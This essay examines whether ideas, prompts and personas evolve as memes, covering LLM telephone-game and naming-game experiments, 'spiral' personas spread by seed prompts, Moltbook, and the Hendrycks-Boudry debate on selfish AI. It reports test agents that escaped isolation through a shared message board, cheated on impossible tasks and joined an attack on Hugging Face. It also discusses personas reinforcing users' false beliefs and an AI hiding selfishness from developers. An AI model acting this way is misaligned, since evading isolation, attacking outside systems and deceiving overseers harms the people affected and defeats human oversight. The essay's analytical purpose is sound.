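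Henrich and his colleagues also argue that skills can accumulate even when copying is poor and what is copied doesn't come in distinct kinds. In a simplified version of a model that Henrich published in 2004, apprentices try to copy the best bowmaker in their village. On average they end up 10 points less skilled than the master, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Out of 100 apprentices, the best will typically be about 12.5 points above the average apprentice, and so 2.5 points better than the master. If the next generation copies that person, the village's best bows improve even though nearly every apprentice is worse than the master. Out of 10 apprentices, the best will typically be only about 7.7 points above the average, which is worse than the master, and the skill will gradually decline.

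In this model, apprentices have to recognize a good bow and care about making one. The experiments on copying successful people suggest that this is realistic. Because the process depends on human judgment at every step, the model supports selection in the minimal sense but not the claim that the bows, or the ideas behind them, evolve for their own benefit.

### When fitness explains something

Even if people did copy ideas accurately, saying that an idea spread because it was fit might not be useful. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner developed this criticism in *Darwinian Creativity and Memetics*, which a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credited with drawing together earlier objections and adding new ones. If "fit" only means that the idea spread, the explanation is circular. If it means that the idea had features that made people adopt it, then the outcome is explained by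 what people wanted and found convincing. Once a historian knows those things, calling the idea a fit meme adds nothing. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) quotes, with some agreement, a similar complaint that memetics offers a way to reinterpret culture but no specific hypotheses.

Biologists can avoid this circularity by saying in advance why one variant should do better than another. In Spiegelman's test tube, the resistant RNA did well because the added substance hindered its copying less, and an experimenter could check this without waiting to see which kind took over. A memeticist could do the same by showing that rhymes with a strong beat are easier to remember and then predicting that they will last longer.

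Human reasons are a harder problem for memetics, because they often do explain why people believe things. Edmonds gives the example of the number 192 bus, which goes from Stockport to central Manchester. He might tell a friend this, but people who need the bus check the timetable rather than rely on a long chain of hearsay. The information is successful because it is true and useful. Usefulness may not explain why people still sing one nursery rhyme and have forgotten another, since almost any rhythmic words might calm a child or teach her to speak. The surviving rhyme may have been easier to remember.

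In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett makes a related point using Einstein's equation E=mc². Physicists accept the equation for good reasons, but most people who pass it on have only a vague idea of what it means. Explaining how it became an icon therefore requires psychology and sociology rather than physics. Dennett concludes that memetics is best understood as a perspective within such disciplines, not as a separate science. This position is much more modest than the one memeticists took in the 1990s, and easier to defend.

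These examples suggest that a memetic explanation is redundant where people adopt something because it serves their purposes and they can tell that it does. It may be useful where many alternatives would serve those purposes equally well, or where the thing that spreads works against those purposes. In the example of the flattering chatbots, if product teams add a phrase of praise because their tests show that users like it, saying "the phrase was fit" repeats what the teams already knew. The phrase would be a better candidate for a memetic explanation if it kept spreading after users had tired of it and the teams had tried to remove it.

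### The witch persecutions

The best case for a memetic explanation comes partly from Boudry, who co-wrote the reply to Hendrycks and rejects the prediction of selfish AI. He had earlier worked with the historian Steije Hofhuis on the witch persecutions in early modern Europe. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) ask how a piece of culture could acquire purposes that conflict with those of the people who hold it. They call this Millikan's challenge, after the philosopher Ruth Millikan, and say that talk of selfish memes is empty unless somebody can meet it.

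Boudry and Hofhuis reject two common views of cultural parasites. One is "panmemetics," the view that all of culture consists of selfish agents that manipulate us without our knowledge. The other counts any custom that reduces biological fitness as a parasite, which they consider too permissive. Contraception, for example, lowers the number of children people have, but people use it because they want fewer children, so it serves their purposes. They reserve the word "parasite" for certain systems of false belief that cultural evolution has shaped and that harm the interests of the people who hold them.

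The witch persecutions killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people, most of them women. Blackmore notes that historians have long wondered why the trials kept spreading when they caused so much suffering. Proposed explanations include a changing climate, poverty and religious conflict. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, present the case as an answer to critics who think cultural Darwinism just restates what everyone already knew in fancier terms. They argue that the beliefs seemed designed to produce large persecutions, although nobody had designed them and no group substantially benefited.

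The witches' sabbath shows how this could work. It was an imaginary nighttime gathering where witches took instructions from the devil. In ProSocial World's *Witch hunting a lethal cultural virus*, Hofhuis explains that belief in the sabbath implied that witches knew each other. A court that held this belief had a reason to ask every suspect who else had been there. According to Nautilus' *Why did witch hunts go viral*, suspects under torture named other people, whom the court could then arrest and torture in turn. A court that thought of witches as solitary villagers who harmed their neighbors' cows had less reason to ask for names.

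Small differences in this process could have large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trial for solitary witchcraft led on average to 0.8 further trials, and each trial involving the sabbath to 1.5. After ten rounds, 100 solitary witchcraft trials would have dwindled to about 11 per round, while 100 sabbath trials would have grown to more than 5,700. Each wave of trials also produced confessions that seemed to confirm the belief behind it. Over time, the versions of the belief that led to the most trials would become the most familiar, whether or not anyone had noticed that they led to more trials.

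This account meets Kronfeldner's criticism better than most. The judges wanted to find witches, which explains why they asked for names, but not why the beliefs they had inherited were so well suited to multiplying trials. Hofhuis and Boudry explain that fit by blind selection, in which nobody chose beliefs for their ability to spread. Because this selection was blind, whereas people direct the development of AI, Boudry can accept the account and still doubt that AI will become selfish.

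The explanation depends on two claims that historians could dispute. The first is that no group gained much from the trials. If one did, for example by seizing the property of the dead, its interests might explain why the belief survived. The second is that the sabbath belief became common because it led to more trials. If it spread mainly because learned authors wrote persuasive books about it, their aims would explain a good deal of its spread. In *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting*, Hofhuis (2024) examines whether persecutors wanted money or power or sincerely believed in witches. He calls his approach qualitative, so it is not the kind of numerical case study that Edmonds asked for. Comparing how many further trials followed in courts with and without the sabbath belief would come closer.

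### Does the end of a field refute its claims?

The closed journal, the small number of articles and Distin's change of vocabulary show that memetics fared poorly in academia, where few scholars found it worth their time. Even that is open to some dispute. Edmonds's farewell article included a graph of Google Scholar results in which mentions of "memetic" peaked in 2001 and then fell steeply. Tyler, an advocate of memetics, repeated the search in November 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He concluded that Edmonds had mistaken a delay in indexing recent papers for a decline. Tyler may well be right about the graph, but a rising count of mentions doesn't show that anyone was getting results, since papers that criticize memetics mention it too.

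Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it and work with it, but he says this cannot show its objective quality. Fields can fail because their founders chose bad problems, and good work can be overlooked, as Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas were for more than thirty years.

Failure counts as evidence if people seriously tried to find something and it wasn't there. By that standard the case against memetics is moderate. Forty-one studies in eight years is not a large effort, and many memeticists spent their time on definitions instead of running tests. But gene-culture theorists also began with a few people and an analogy with biology, and they produced testable predictions. In *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore considered whether the idea was simply wrong, but claimed that findings in robotics, neuroscience and animal behavior had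 confirmed several of its key predictions. Those findings support memetics only if other theories of social learning would not have predicted them as well.

The three substantive criticisms don't depend on anyone's career. Whether people copy ideas or rebuild them is an empirical question, and the evidence favors rebuilding for much of culture. Whether memetic explanations add anything to human reasons is partly a question about explanation, but the examples of Edmonds's bus and the witch trials show that evidence can settle it in particular cases. The dispute over units is mainly conceptual and would have mattered less if memeticists had settled for measuring traits.

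None of the three refutes the claim that culture undergoes selection in the minimal sense. Gene-culture theorists believe this too, but they disagree with memeticists about who benefits. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, Blackmore maintains that language, music and technology evolved for their own sake, as parasites that often became helpful to their hosts. Her rivals generally treat benefit to genes as the final test. In 2019, after a meeting about the two theories, she wondered on her website whether they really differed and whether any prediction could tell them apart. She wrote that if they were the same, she "might as well give up on memetics".

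For AI, the failure of memetics therefore bears mainly on claims that prompts, phrases or personas have interests of their own, or that they spread because of their own properties rather than what people want from them. Anyone who makes such a claim has to meet the burden that Edmonds described. Computers make part of this easier, because a prompt is a physical record outside anyone's head, software can copy it exactly, and researchers can search for later versions. But if a thousand people paste a prompt from the same web page, each copy is only one step from the source, just as each passenger's knowledge of a bus timetable comes straight from the timetable. Evolution would require people or language models to copy the prompt from each other, change it and pass the changed versions on for many rounds. Experiments with language models can now test this directly.

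## Whether prompts and personas spread between language models as memes would

Software can copy a prompt exactly, but a model that receives the prompt may summarize it, answer it or rewrite it, and the result depends on the model's training as well as the prompt. If a second model works from the first one's output, the original may survive or drift toward whatever such models tend to write. Sperber's distinction between copying and cultural attraction therefore applies to language models too. With models, though, researchers can run the same chain many times and see where it ends up.

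### Fifty retellings

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass a text down a chain, as children pass a whispered message in the game. The first model received a human-written text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Its output then went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The 20 starting texts came from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. With six models and five runs of each combination, there were 1,800 chains.

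At every step they scored the text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity of tone, reading difficulty and length. To find out how much a chain's starting point still mattered at the end, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains after 50 steps. If s is 1, texts that began far apart finish just as far apart, and if s is 0, they all finish in the same place on average. For slopes in between, applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed value, I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength.

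Suppose that I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. An angry text that starts at −0.5 will finish at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 will finish at 0.58. The gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.28, and further retelling would bring both texts toward 0.5. The slope resembles heritability, except that it compares ancestors with descendants 50 generations later, so a strong attractor means weak inheritance over those 50 generations.

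Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and soon fell almost to zero. Positivity was more stable, and its original variation across texts largely remained when models rephrased them.

One starting text was a furious message to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at his service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, it had become a tribute to a dead friend. When the model instead took inspiration from the text for 50 rounds, the result was a reflection on empathy and authentic relationships. After 50 rephrasings, the message still ended a friendship over a false accusation and disrespectful remarks about Vietnam, but most of the insults were gone.

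The continued and inspired versions are clear examples of cultural attraction, since almost nothing specific to the original survived. The rephrased version is only partly an example, since it kept the subject and the complaint while its tone moved toward the politeness that developers train into chatbots. A follow-up experiment with one model supports the idea that the difference comes from how much freedom a model has to change the text. The instructions ranged from "very minor" changes to "radical" ones, and attraction grew with the permitted change for every property except length.

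The attractor's position also depended on which model did the rewriting. In chains that alternated between two models, the attractor often lay between the positions for each model alone. Fine-tuned models had stronger attraction for toxicity and weaker attraction for difficulty than versions that had received only initial training. These results fit Sperber's view that the receiver does much to shape what is passed on.

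These results leave more room for selection than the word "attractor" may suggest. If each of the 50 steps shrinks differences by the same proportion, even a final slope of 0.1 means that each step preserved about 95.5 percent of the difference, because 0.955 to the 50th power is about 0.1. Selection at every step could act on differences that fade so slowly. It would have much less variation to act on in toxicity, where differences collapsed early.

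For two of the models, positivity settled around two values instead of one. This resembles the stories about a fish that everyone remembers as either 20 or 80 centimeters long. If the starting text influences which value a chain reaches, there are two lasting variants, and one could displace the other.

The experiment could not show such a displacement because each text had exactly one successor, whatever it contained, so there was inheritance but no selection. The four scores are also crude, since two equally cheerful texts may have nothing else in common. Measuring whether a particular phrase or idea survives would test memetics more directly.

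### Agreeing on a letter

Variants did compete in an experiment that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group.

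At first the agents rarely matched. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon all the agents were using it. With three of the four models, the agents agreed by round 15. With the oldest, Llama 2, they took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

The agents copied each other very reliably. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a success and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a failure. Switching meant adopting the letter their partner had used, since there were only two. The letters did not change gradually, as messages do in the telephone game, because a letter is either the same or different.

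This is good evidence of transmission. All the agents in a run had the same weights and instructions, yet different runs ended with different letters, so an agent's final choice must have depended on what it had seen other agents do. The conditions for selection in the minimal sense were also present, because letters differed, some gained more users than others, and agents passed them on unchanged.

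Ashery and colleagues also found a form of attraction that they had not built in. Some letters won more often than expected by chance, even in models whose first choices showed no preference. Choosing between M and Q, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time in its first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, but 56.3 percent of the time by its third. The bias came from how agents responded to their history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M about 85 percent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 percent of the time.

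To test how firmly a convention held, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other letter. For one model, committing 2 percent of the agents, or one agent in a population of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. For another model, overturning the stronger letter took 67 percent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. How well a variant spread therefore depended heavily on the model that received it.

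The setup favored copying in two ways. Agents earned points for matching, whereas a chatbot usually gains nothing by repeating another chatbot's phrase. They also chose from a fixed list, so new variants could not arise and accumulate as they did in Ray's virtual world. The experiment shows that models can pass on an arbitrary convention exactly, but not that they can produce the open-ended evolution that memetic accounts usually describe.

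Both teams used models from 2024 or earlier, and models from 2026 may distort text less. In the telephone game, the larger Llama 3 model showed weaker attraction than the smaller one, and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than the older GPT-3.5. If that pattern continues, models will retell text more faithfully as they improve.

### Telling copying from a common cause

When agents in the naming game could choose any letter of the alphabet, they always settled on A. Copying isn't needed to explain this agreement, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A in their first game, before they had seen anyone else play.

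The same problem affects nearly every case outside the laboratory. If a thousand chatbots adopt the same mystical persona, it may have spread from chat to chat. But the chatbots may also run on the same weights, and similar users may have drawn out the persona independently, without any copying between chats. Because millions of people use the same few language models, a common cause is a far more serious rival explanation for chatbots than for human customs.

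Three kinds of evidence help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Expected if text carries the persona | Expected if each model produces it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | It appears in a new model after someone brings text from the old one | It appears in some models without such text, and in others not even with it |
| Exposure | It is much more common in chats that contain the text | It is about equally common with and without the text |
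| Wording | Later versions repeat accidental details of earlier ones | Versions share themes but not accidental details |

Shared wording can be evidence of copying, as it is in medieval manuscripts. If two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third, but scribes can tell similar stories without any copying.

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, so two supposedly unrelated models may have learned the same character from the same source. The best evidence on whether exposure to a text changes a chatbot's behavior would come from randomly assigning texts to chats, because people who choose to paste in a mystical prompt probably also talk to the chatbot differently.

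Passing the exposure test also doesn't show how much the text contributed, since a prompt may only call up a persona the model had already learned. To show inheritance, a researcher would have to start with different prompts and find that the resulting personas differ in corresponding ways.

### The spiral personas

In September 2025 Adele Lopez described a likely candidate for memetic spread in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She had read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by people who believed their chatbot had "awakened." The chatbots talked about spirals, recursion, consciousness and a flame of self-awareness. Many of these users then posted the chatbot's manifestos, started online communities for it or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez calls the characters spiral personas and considers most of them parasitic, because they reinforced their users'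 false beliefs and led the users to spread them further.

The users spread two kinds of text. Seeds are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Spores are longer records of a particular persona, which its user can load into a new chat to restore it. Some users also wrote manifestos, saying they wanted to get the ideas into the training data of later models.

The timing suggests that the cases had a common cause. Lopez found almost no cases that fit the pattern before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. The vast majority began with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. She suspects that an update to the model in late March caused the increase, though an April update that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats may also have contributed. The phenomenon subsided in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for a few days. If the main cause had been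 users passing seeds to one another, there would be no obvious reason for cases to depend so heavily on one model.

Users also seem to have reached the same themes independently. Some were upset that strangers had published what they thought were their own private insights, which suggests that they had not knowingly copied anything. A commenter on the post, who had collected strange model outputs for years, quoted similar writing about recursion, voids and self-awareness from models available in 2023, which cannot have learned it from seeds that people posted in 2025.

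Even so, copying probably explains some of the cases. Lopez suspects that GPT-4o was almost the only model to adopt a spiral persona without prompting, but that users could produce one in nearly any large model if they tried. Many users moved their persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, often because the chatbot suggested it. Whether the persona appeared in those models seems to have depended on the text users brought. Lopez found one apparent exception, a man who seemed to have used only the Chinese model DeepSeek.

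She also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, which users considered less prone to such personas, and about half of them worked. That result is hard to interpret without a comparison. If an equally long passage of mystical poetry would have worked as often, the seeds did little more than set a mood.

Another commenter on the post suggested an analogy with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. A prion passes on hardly any information, because the other protein could already fold into that shape. On this view, a seed resembles Sperber's five-pointed star, which people recognize and then draw from memory.

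The prion analogy is less convincing for spores, which may contain a persona's name, history and manner of speaking. One user reported that he had condensed his persona into a short text and used it to bring back the same character on models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, though models that reason at length before answering soon dropped it. If his report is accurate, it is the clearest example of a persona crossing between unrelated models. But he judged the resemblance himself, and he said he had been in an altered mental state for months at the time.

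Lopez ran a small test of how much such texts convey. Some personas exchange messages made of emoji and alchemical symbols, and she asked several models to translate one without telling them where it came from. Most of the translations mentioned cycles, freedom of thought and healing. Kimi K2 interpreted the message as practical advice about protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and one version of Claude found no meaning in it. Lopez concluded that the message communicated something, but with poor fidelity.

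So the spiral personas only partly pass the tests. They have reportedly spread to unrelated models, and there are some signs that exposure matters outside GPT-4o, but no one has traced how a seed's wording changed from copy to copy. Lopez herself left open whether "ache," a word the personas often use for the lack of memory between chats, had spread or arisen independently. Her cases also came from a search for accounts that fitted the pattern, so they cannot show how often people posted or pasted seeds without effect.

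A fairly simple experiment could further test whether seeds pass on their differences. Researchers could start fresh chats on several companies' models with one of two seeds, with a human mystical text of the same length, or with no text. They could then ask each resulting persona to write its own seed, use that seed to start another fresh chat, and repeat the process for ten rounds. If judges who didn't know the starting conditions could still tell the two families of seeds apart, the seeds would be carrying inherited differences. If every chain ended with the same spiral persona, most of that persona would be coming from the models.

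#### Why users pass the texts on

Even if seeds do carry personas, that doesn't explain why people post them. A commenter on Lopez's post raised a version of Kronfeldner's criticism, objecting that the parasite analogy leaves out what users believe. Anyone who thinks a sentient being is trapped in a chatbot has an understandable reason to help it. The commenter compared calling this parasitism to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it.

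Another reader replied that ignoring the content made the pattern of spread easier to see. The first commenter answered that you can't predict which texts will spread without knowing how they affect people's choices. That seems right, but selection still matters. A user's beliefs can explain why she posts a seed, while the history of earlier seeds explains why the one she found was so good at producing them. Hofhuis and Boudry explain the witches' sabbath in the same way, but they had court records of who named whom, and nobody has yet assembled a comparable record for seeds.

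*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, examines what the parasite view predicts and proposes separating a persona's intent from the fitness of the pattern. A persona that never mentions spreading may spread widely if users find it moving, while one that demands to be copied may not spread at all. The distinction avoids a common confusion, since a manifesto about survival is not itself evidence that selection produced it.

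### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modeled on Reddit, seemed to offer a much better chance to observe memes passing between machines. Agents post, comment and vote in communities organized by topic. The site opened in late January 2026, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a report of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's homepage later listed over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

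Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, tracked 148,000 of these agents over the first month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to their communities and enforced them on each other. The differences between communities matter because one would expect a single style across the whole site if the weights alone determined how agents wrote.

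But the communities also have different topics. The same model writes differently about poetry than about software bugs, even if it has never read another agent's post on either. A stronger test would compare communities that share a topic but have different norms. Another would show some new agents a community's earlier posts and others only its name. If only the agents that saw the posts converged, that would be evidence of transmission.

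Agents on Moltbook may respond to each other very little. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the site may be largely "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior," which looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange. It also suggests that agents may instead socialize in ways very different from human conversation. If the first interpretation is right, few ideas would go through the many rounds of copying and change that evolution requires.

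Attention on the site was unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. On average, a post in that group received about 260 times as many upvotes as a post outside it. This inequality could produce intense selection if agents imitated popular posts. But agents can upvote a post without copying it, so a popular post may have no successors.

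Human involvement is a further complication. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Yet the agents work as personal assistants and coding tools for people, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners* notes that an agent can link its account to a human operator. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an article whose title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control." A wave of similar posts could therefore reflect what many owners wanted their agents to write. *Let There Be Claws* also raises the possibility that central promotion and outside coordination produced some of the structure that looks spontaneous.

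Moltbook gives reasonable evidence that agents in the same community come to behave alike. That evidence does not yet pass the exposure test or the wording test, and the agents' human owners are a common cause that the laboratory experiments did not have.

### Agents on a shared message board

The best evidence of copying between agents comes from a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models.

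Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and private reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They could therefore often see what an agent had read just before it changed its behavior. Researchers who study Reddit users have no comparable evidence.

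Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, and three hours later 76 agents had posted 1,953. As the attack got under way, 533 agents were active on the board, and the share taking part in the attack rose steeply from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent reported a breakthrough.

#### A convention with a visible history

The way the agents organized their messages is a clearer example of descent than the attack. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave messages for it. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea in response to clutter on the main board. In its reasoning, it described this as introducing a new convention, and Wijk and colleagues believe the first agent's mailbox had not inspired it.

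The second agent's version caught on slowly. About eight hours later another agent had an inbox, and within minutes yet another looked at that inbox, noted in its reasoning that it would use the new convention, and made its own. Its inbox eventually collected 124 entries.

The wording fits this history. The first inventor called its creation a "mailbox." The second called its own an "inbox," and the agent that knowingly copied the idea used the same word. Other agents used "mailbox," so they may have got the idea from the failed first attempt or come up with it independently.

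The agent that founded the board began its first message with the letters "zz," an even more arbitrary detail, and agents consistently began their later messages the same way. Messages quoted from a slightly older board, which the founder did not know about, lack those letters. Hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have chosen that opening independently. The founder wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

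A third practice, signing messages digitally, outlasted the agents that began it. Agents started adding signatures to prove who had written a message after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice from the messages they found there.

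These conventions pass the exposure test in the cases where the agents' reasoning shows them reading and then copying, and they pass the wording test fairly well. They provide little evidence on the test of unrelated models, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest ran on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to search an enormous number of messages and found that it made mistakes, so they may have missed earlier instances of copying.

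The agents copied selectively, and no human did the selecting, but the copying was not obviously blind. One agent copied the inbox because it expected a shorter list of messages to be easier to read, and agents adopted signatures to solve a problem they had noticed. Explaining why those practices spread requires mentioning what the agents were trying to do, just as explaining the spread of spiral personas requires mentioning what human users believe about them. The opening letters "zz" are a better example of something that spread without an advantage over the alternatives, since almost any other opening would have worked as well once everyone used it.

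#### What the agents had in common

Copying explains the conventions much better than it explains why agents started message boards. OpenAI says that it erased an earlier board on July 6, when it replaced the system that the agents had been misusing. On July 8, agents in the new test started two more boards, apparently without knowing about each other. They cannot have learned the idea from the erased messages.

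The agents did share weights and tools, and many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training included cooperation with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether training had produced the behavior, so training's contribution remains unknown.

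The distinction affects what deleting a board can achieve. Deletion removes the inboxes, signatures and opening letters, unless an agent has kept a record of them elsewhere. But it doesn't change whatever makes agents with the same weights and the same impossible task build another board two days later.

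## The objection that AI systems are designed, not evolved

Agents on OpenAI's message board adopted inboxes because they expected inboxes to be useful. Companies use even more foresight when they make AI models. Engineers build a new version because they think it will work better, testers compare it with the old one, and managers decide whether to release it. Many critics of Darwinian accounts doubt that a process with so much planning will produce the traits that natural selection produced in animals.

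The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a simple version of this objection in 2019. They argued that humans want to dominate others because humans evolved by natural selection, and that there is no reason to expect the same desire in machines, which don't come about that way. Hendrycks answers that AI development also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that answer but still reject his conclusion that AI will become selfish.

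### From selection to selfishness

The disagreement is over why natural selection has so often made animals selfish. Boudry and Friederich think the reason applies only to blind selection.

In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food will leave more offspring in almost any circumstances. Blind selection therefore favors self-preservation in nearly every species, with a few well-understood exceptions, such as social insects that die defending their hive.

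Pet dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet selfishness becomes rarer among them because people control which dogs breed. Owners often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding, so meek dogs leave more puppies. Darwin wrote of such breeding that "Man selects only for his own good." Among fighting dogs, aggression became more common because their breeders wanted it.

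Boudry and Friederich think that people shape AI models much as they shape dogs. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and chose what it should be like. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself with small changes and outcompeting other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

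Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift." He uses the minimal sense of selection to establish that AI systems evolve, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that one theory covers both. But anyone who wants to predict which traits will spread has to know what the selector favors.

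In the Price equation, the covariance between aggression and number of pups may well be positive among stray dogs fighting over scraps, but it is negative among pets, so aggression declines in pets.

The charge is fair wherever Hendrycks argues from natural selection in general. He also argues that companies and armies will adopt ruthless agents because their rivals do. That argument avoids the ambiguity, since he specifies who selects and what they select for. It depends on evidence about companies and armies, and evolutionary theory adds little to it.

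### Who controls reproduction

Biologists most often decide whether animals are domesticated by asking who controls their reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral and are again subject to blind selection.

By this test, today's commercial models are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue. Systems that engineers improve with genetic algorithms, in which a program generates many variants and keeps the best, are also domesticated as long as people decide when to run the process and what to do with the results.

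A domesticated AI is one whose reproduction people control, and it can still be dangerous if they select for harmful traits. If an army selects weapons for how well they kill, it will get lethal weapons even though its engineers completely control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the American Bully XL, a dog breed that people selected for aggression and that sometimes endangers its own owners.

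The AI researcher Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, was more optimistic about the choices. He wrote that a system that didn't do what people wanted would be "severely unfit and soon die out." That is reasonable to expect when people notice the failure.

Hendrycks worried about failures that developers don't notice. An AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an AI would try to subvert its own domestication, but point out that it would already have to be selfish. The deception therefore doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and developers would have to fail at every stage to reverse the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

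### Darwinian spaces

Real cases of selection fall along a range, not just into the two kinds described so far. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He places them in a "Darwinian space", a graph whose axes measure features such as how faithfully offspring inherit from their parents. Paradigm cases, in one corner, have the features that let selection build complicated adaptations like eyes. Marginal cases meet the minimal conditions but lie farther from that corner.

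*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of the same title. Sterelny gives the cells of a worker ant as an example of a population with little potential for change. The cells reproduce and vary, and some variations affect how much they reproduce, but the population cannot produce anything very new.

Dennett describes what happens when a population scores low on one of the axes. If inheritance is too inaccurate, adaptations fade faster than they accumulate. If small changes in a trait cause large and erratic changes in success (a rugged fitness landscape), the population gets stuck because it can't reach better traits through a series of small improvements. If success doesn't depend on an individual's own features, which individuals succeed is close to random.

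AI development is near the paradigm corner on some dimensions and far from it on others. Boudry and Friederich discuss most of the features in the table below. The entries on competition, intrinsic features and specialization are rougher judgments.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | Current AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High, with occasional errors | Near perfect for duplicated weights, much lower for a model trained from scratch |
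| Source of variation | Plentiful and undirected | Plentiful, mostly changes that engineers expect to help |
| Competition | One individual's success leaves less room for others | Strong for users, money and chips, though one company can sell several models |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so small changes have small effects | Mixed, with small steps in training and large jumps between releases |
| Intrinsic features | Success comes from an individual's own traits | Partly, since price and marketing also matter |
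| Reproductive specialization | High, as with eggs and sperm | High, since the copies that answer users rarely have successors |
| Route of inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Directedness | Nobody plans the variation or the selection | People plan much of both |

A cell copying its DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair then remove at least 99 percent of those errors. The few that remain supply new variation. Software usually copies a file of weights without errors, so AI models vary only if someone or something changes them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects these changes to be copying errors or deliberate ones, or small or large.

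*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) supports Godfrey-Smith's view that competing to reproduce is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations. AI companies certainly compete, but individual copies of a chatbot hardly do, because they resemble the cells of a body. However well a liver cell works, it leaves no descendants in the next generation of people, because only eggs and sperm do. Likewise, a copy of a chatbot that handles a conversation brilliantly gets no successor unless the company trains its next model on that conversation.

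Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when companies borrow freely from each other, because the lines of descent become too tangled. This is one of their weaker points. They acknowledge that bacteria also take in genes from distant relatives, yet bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

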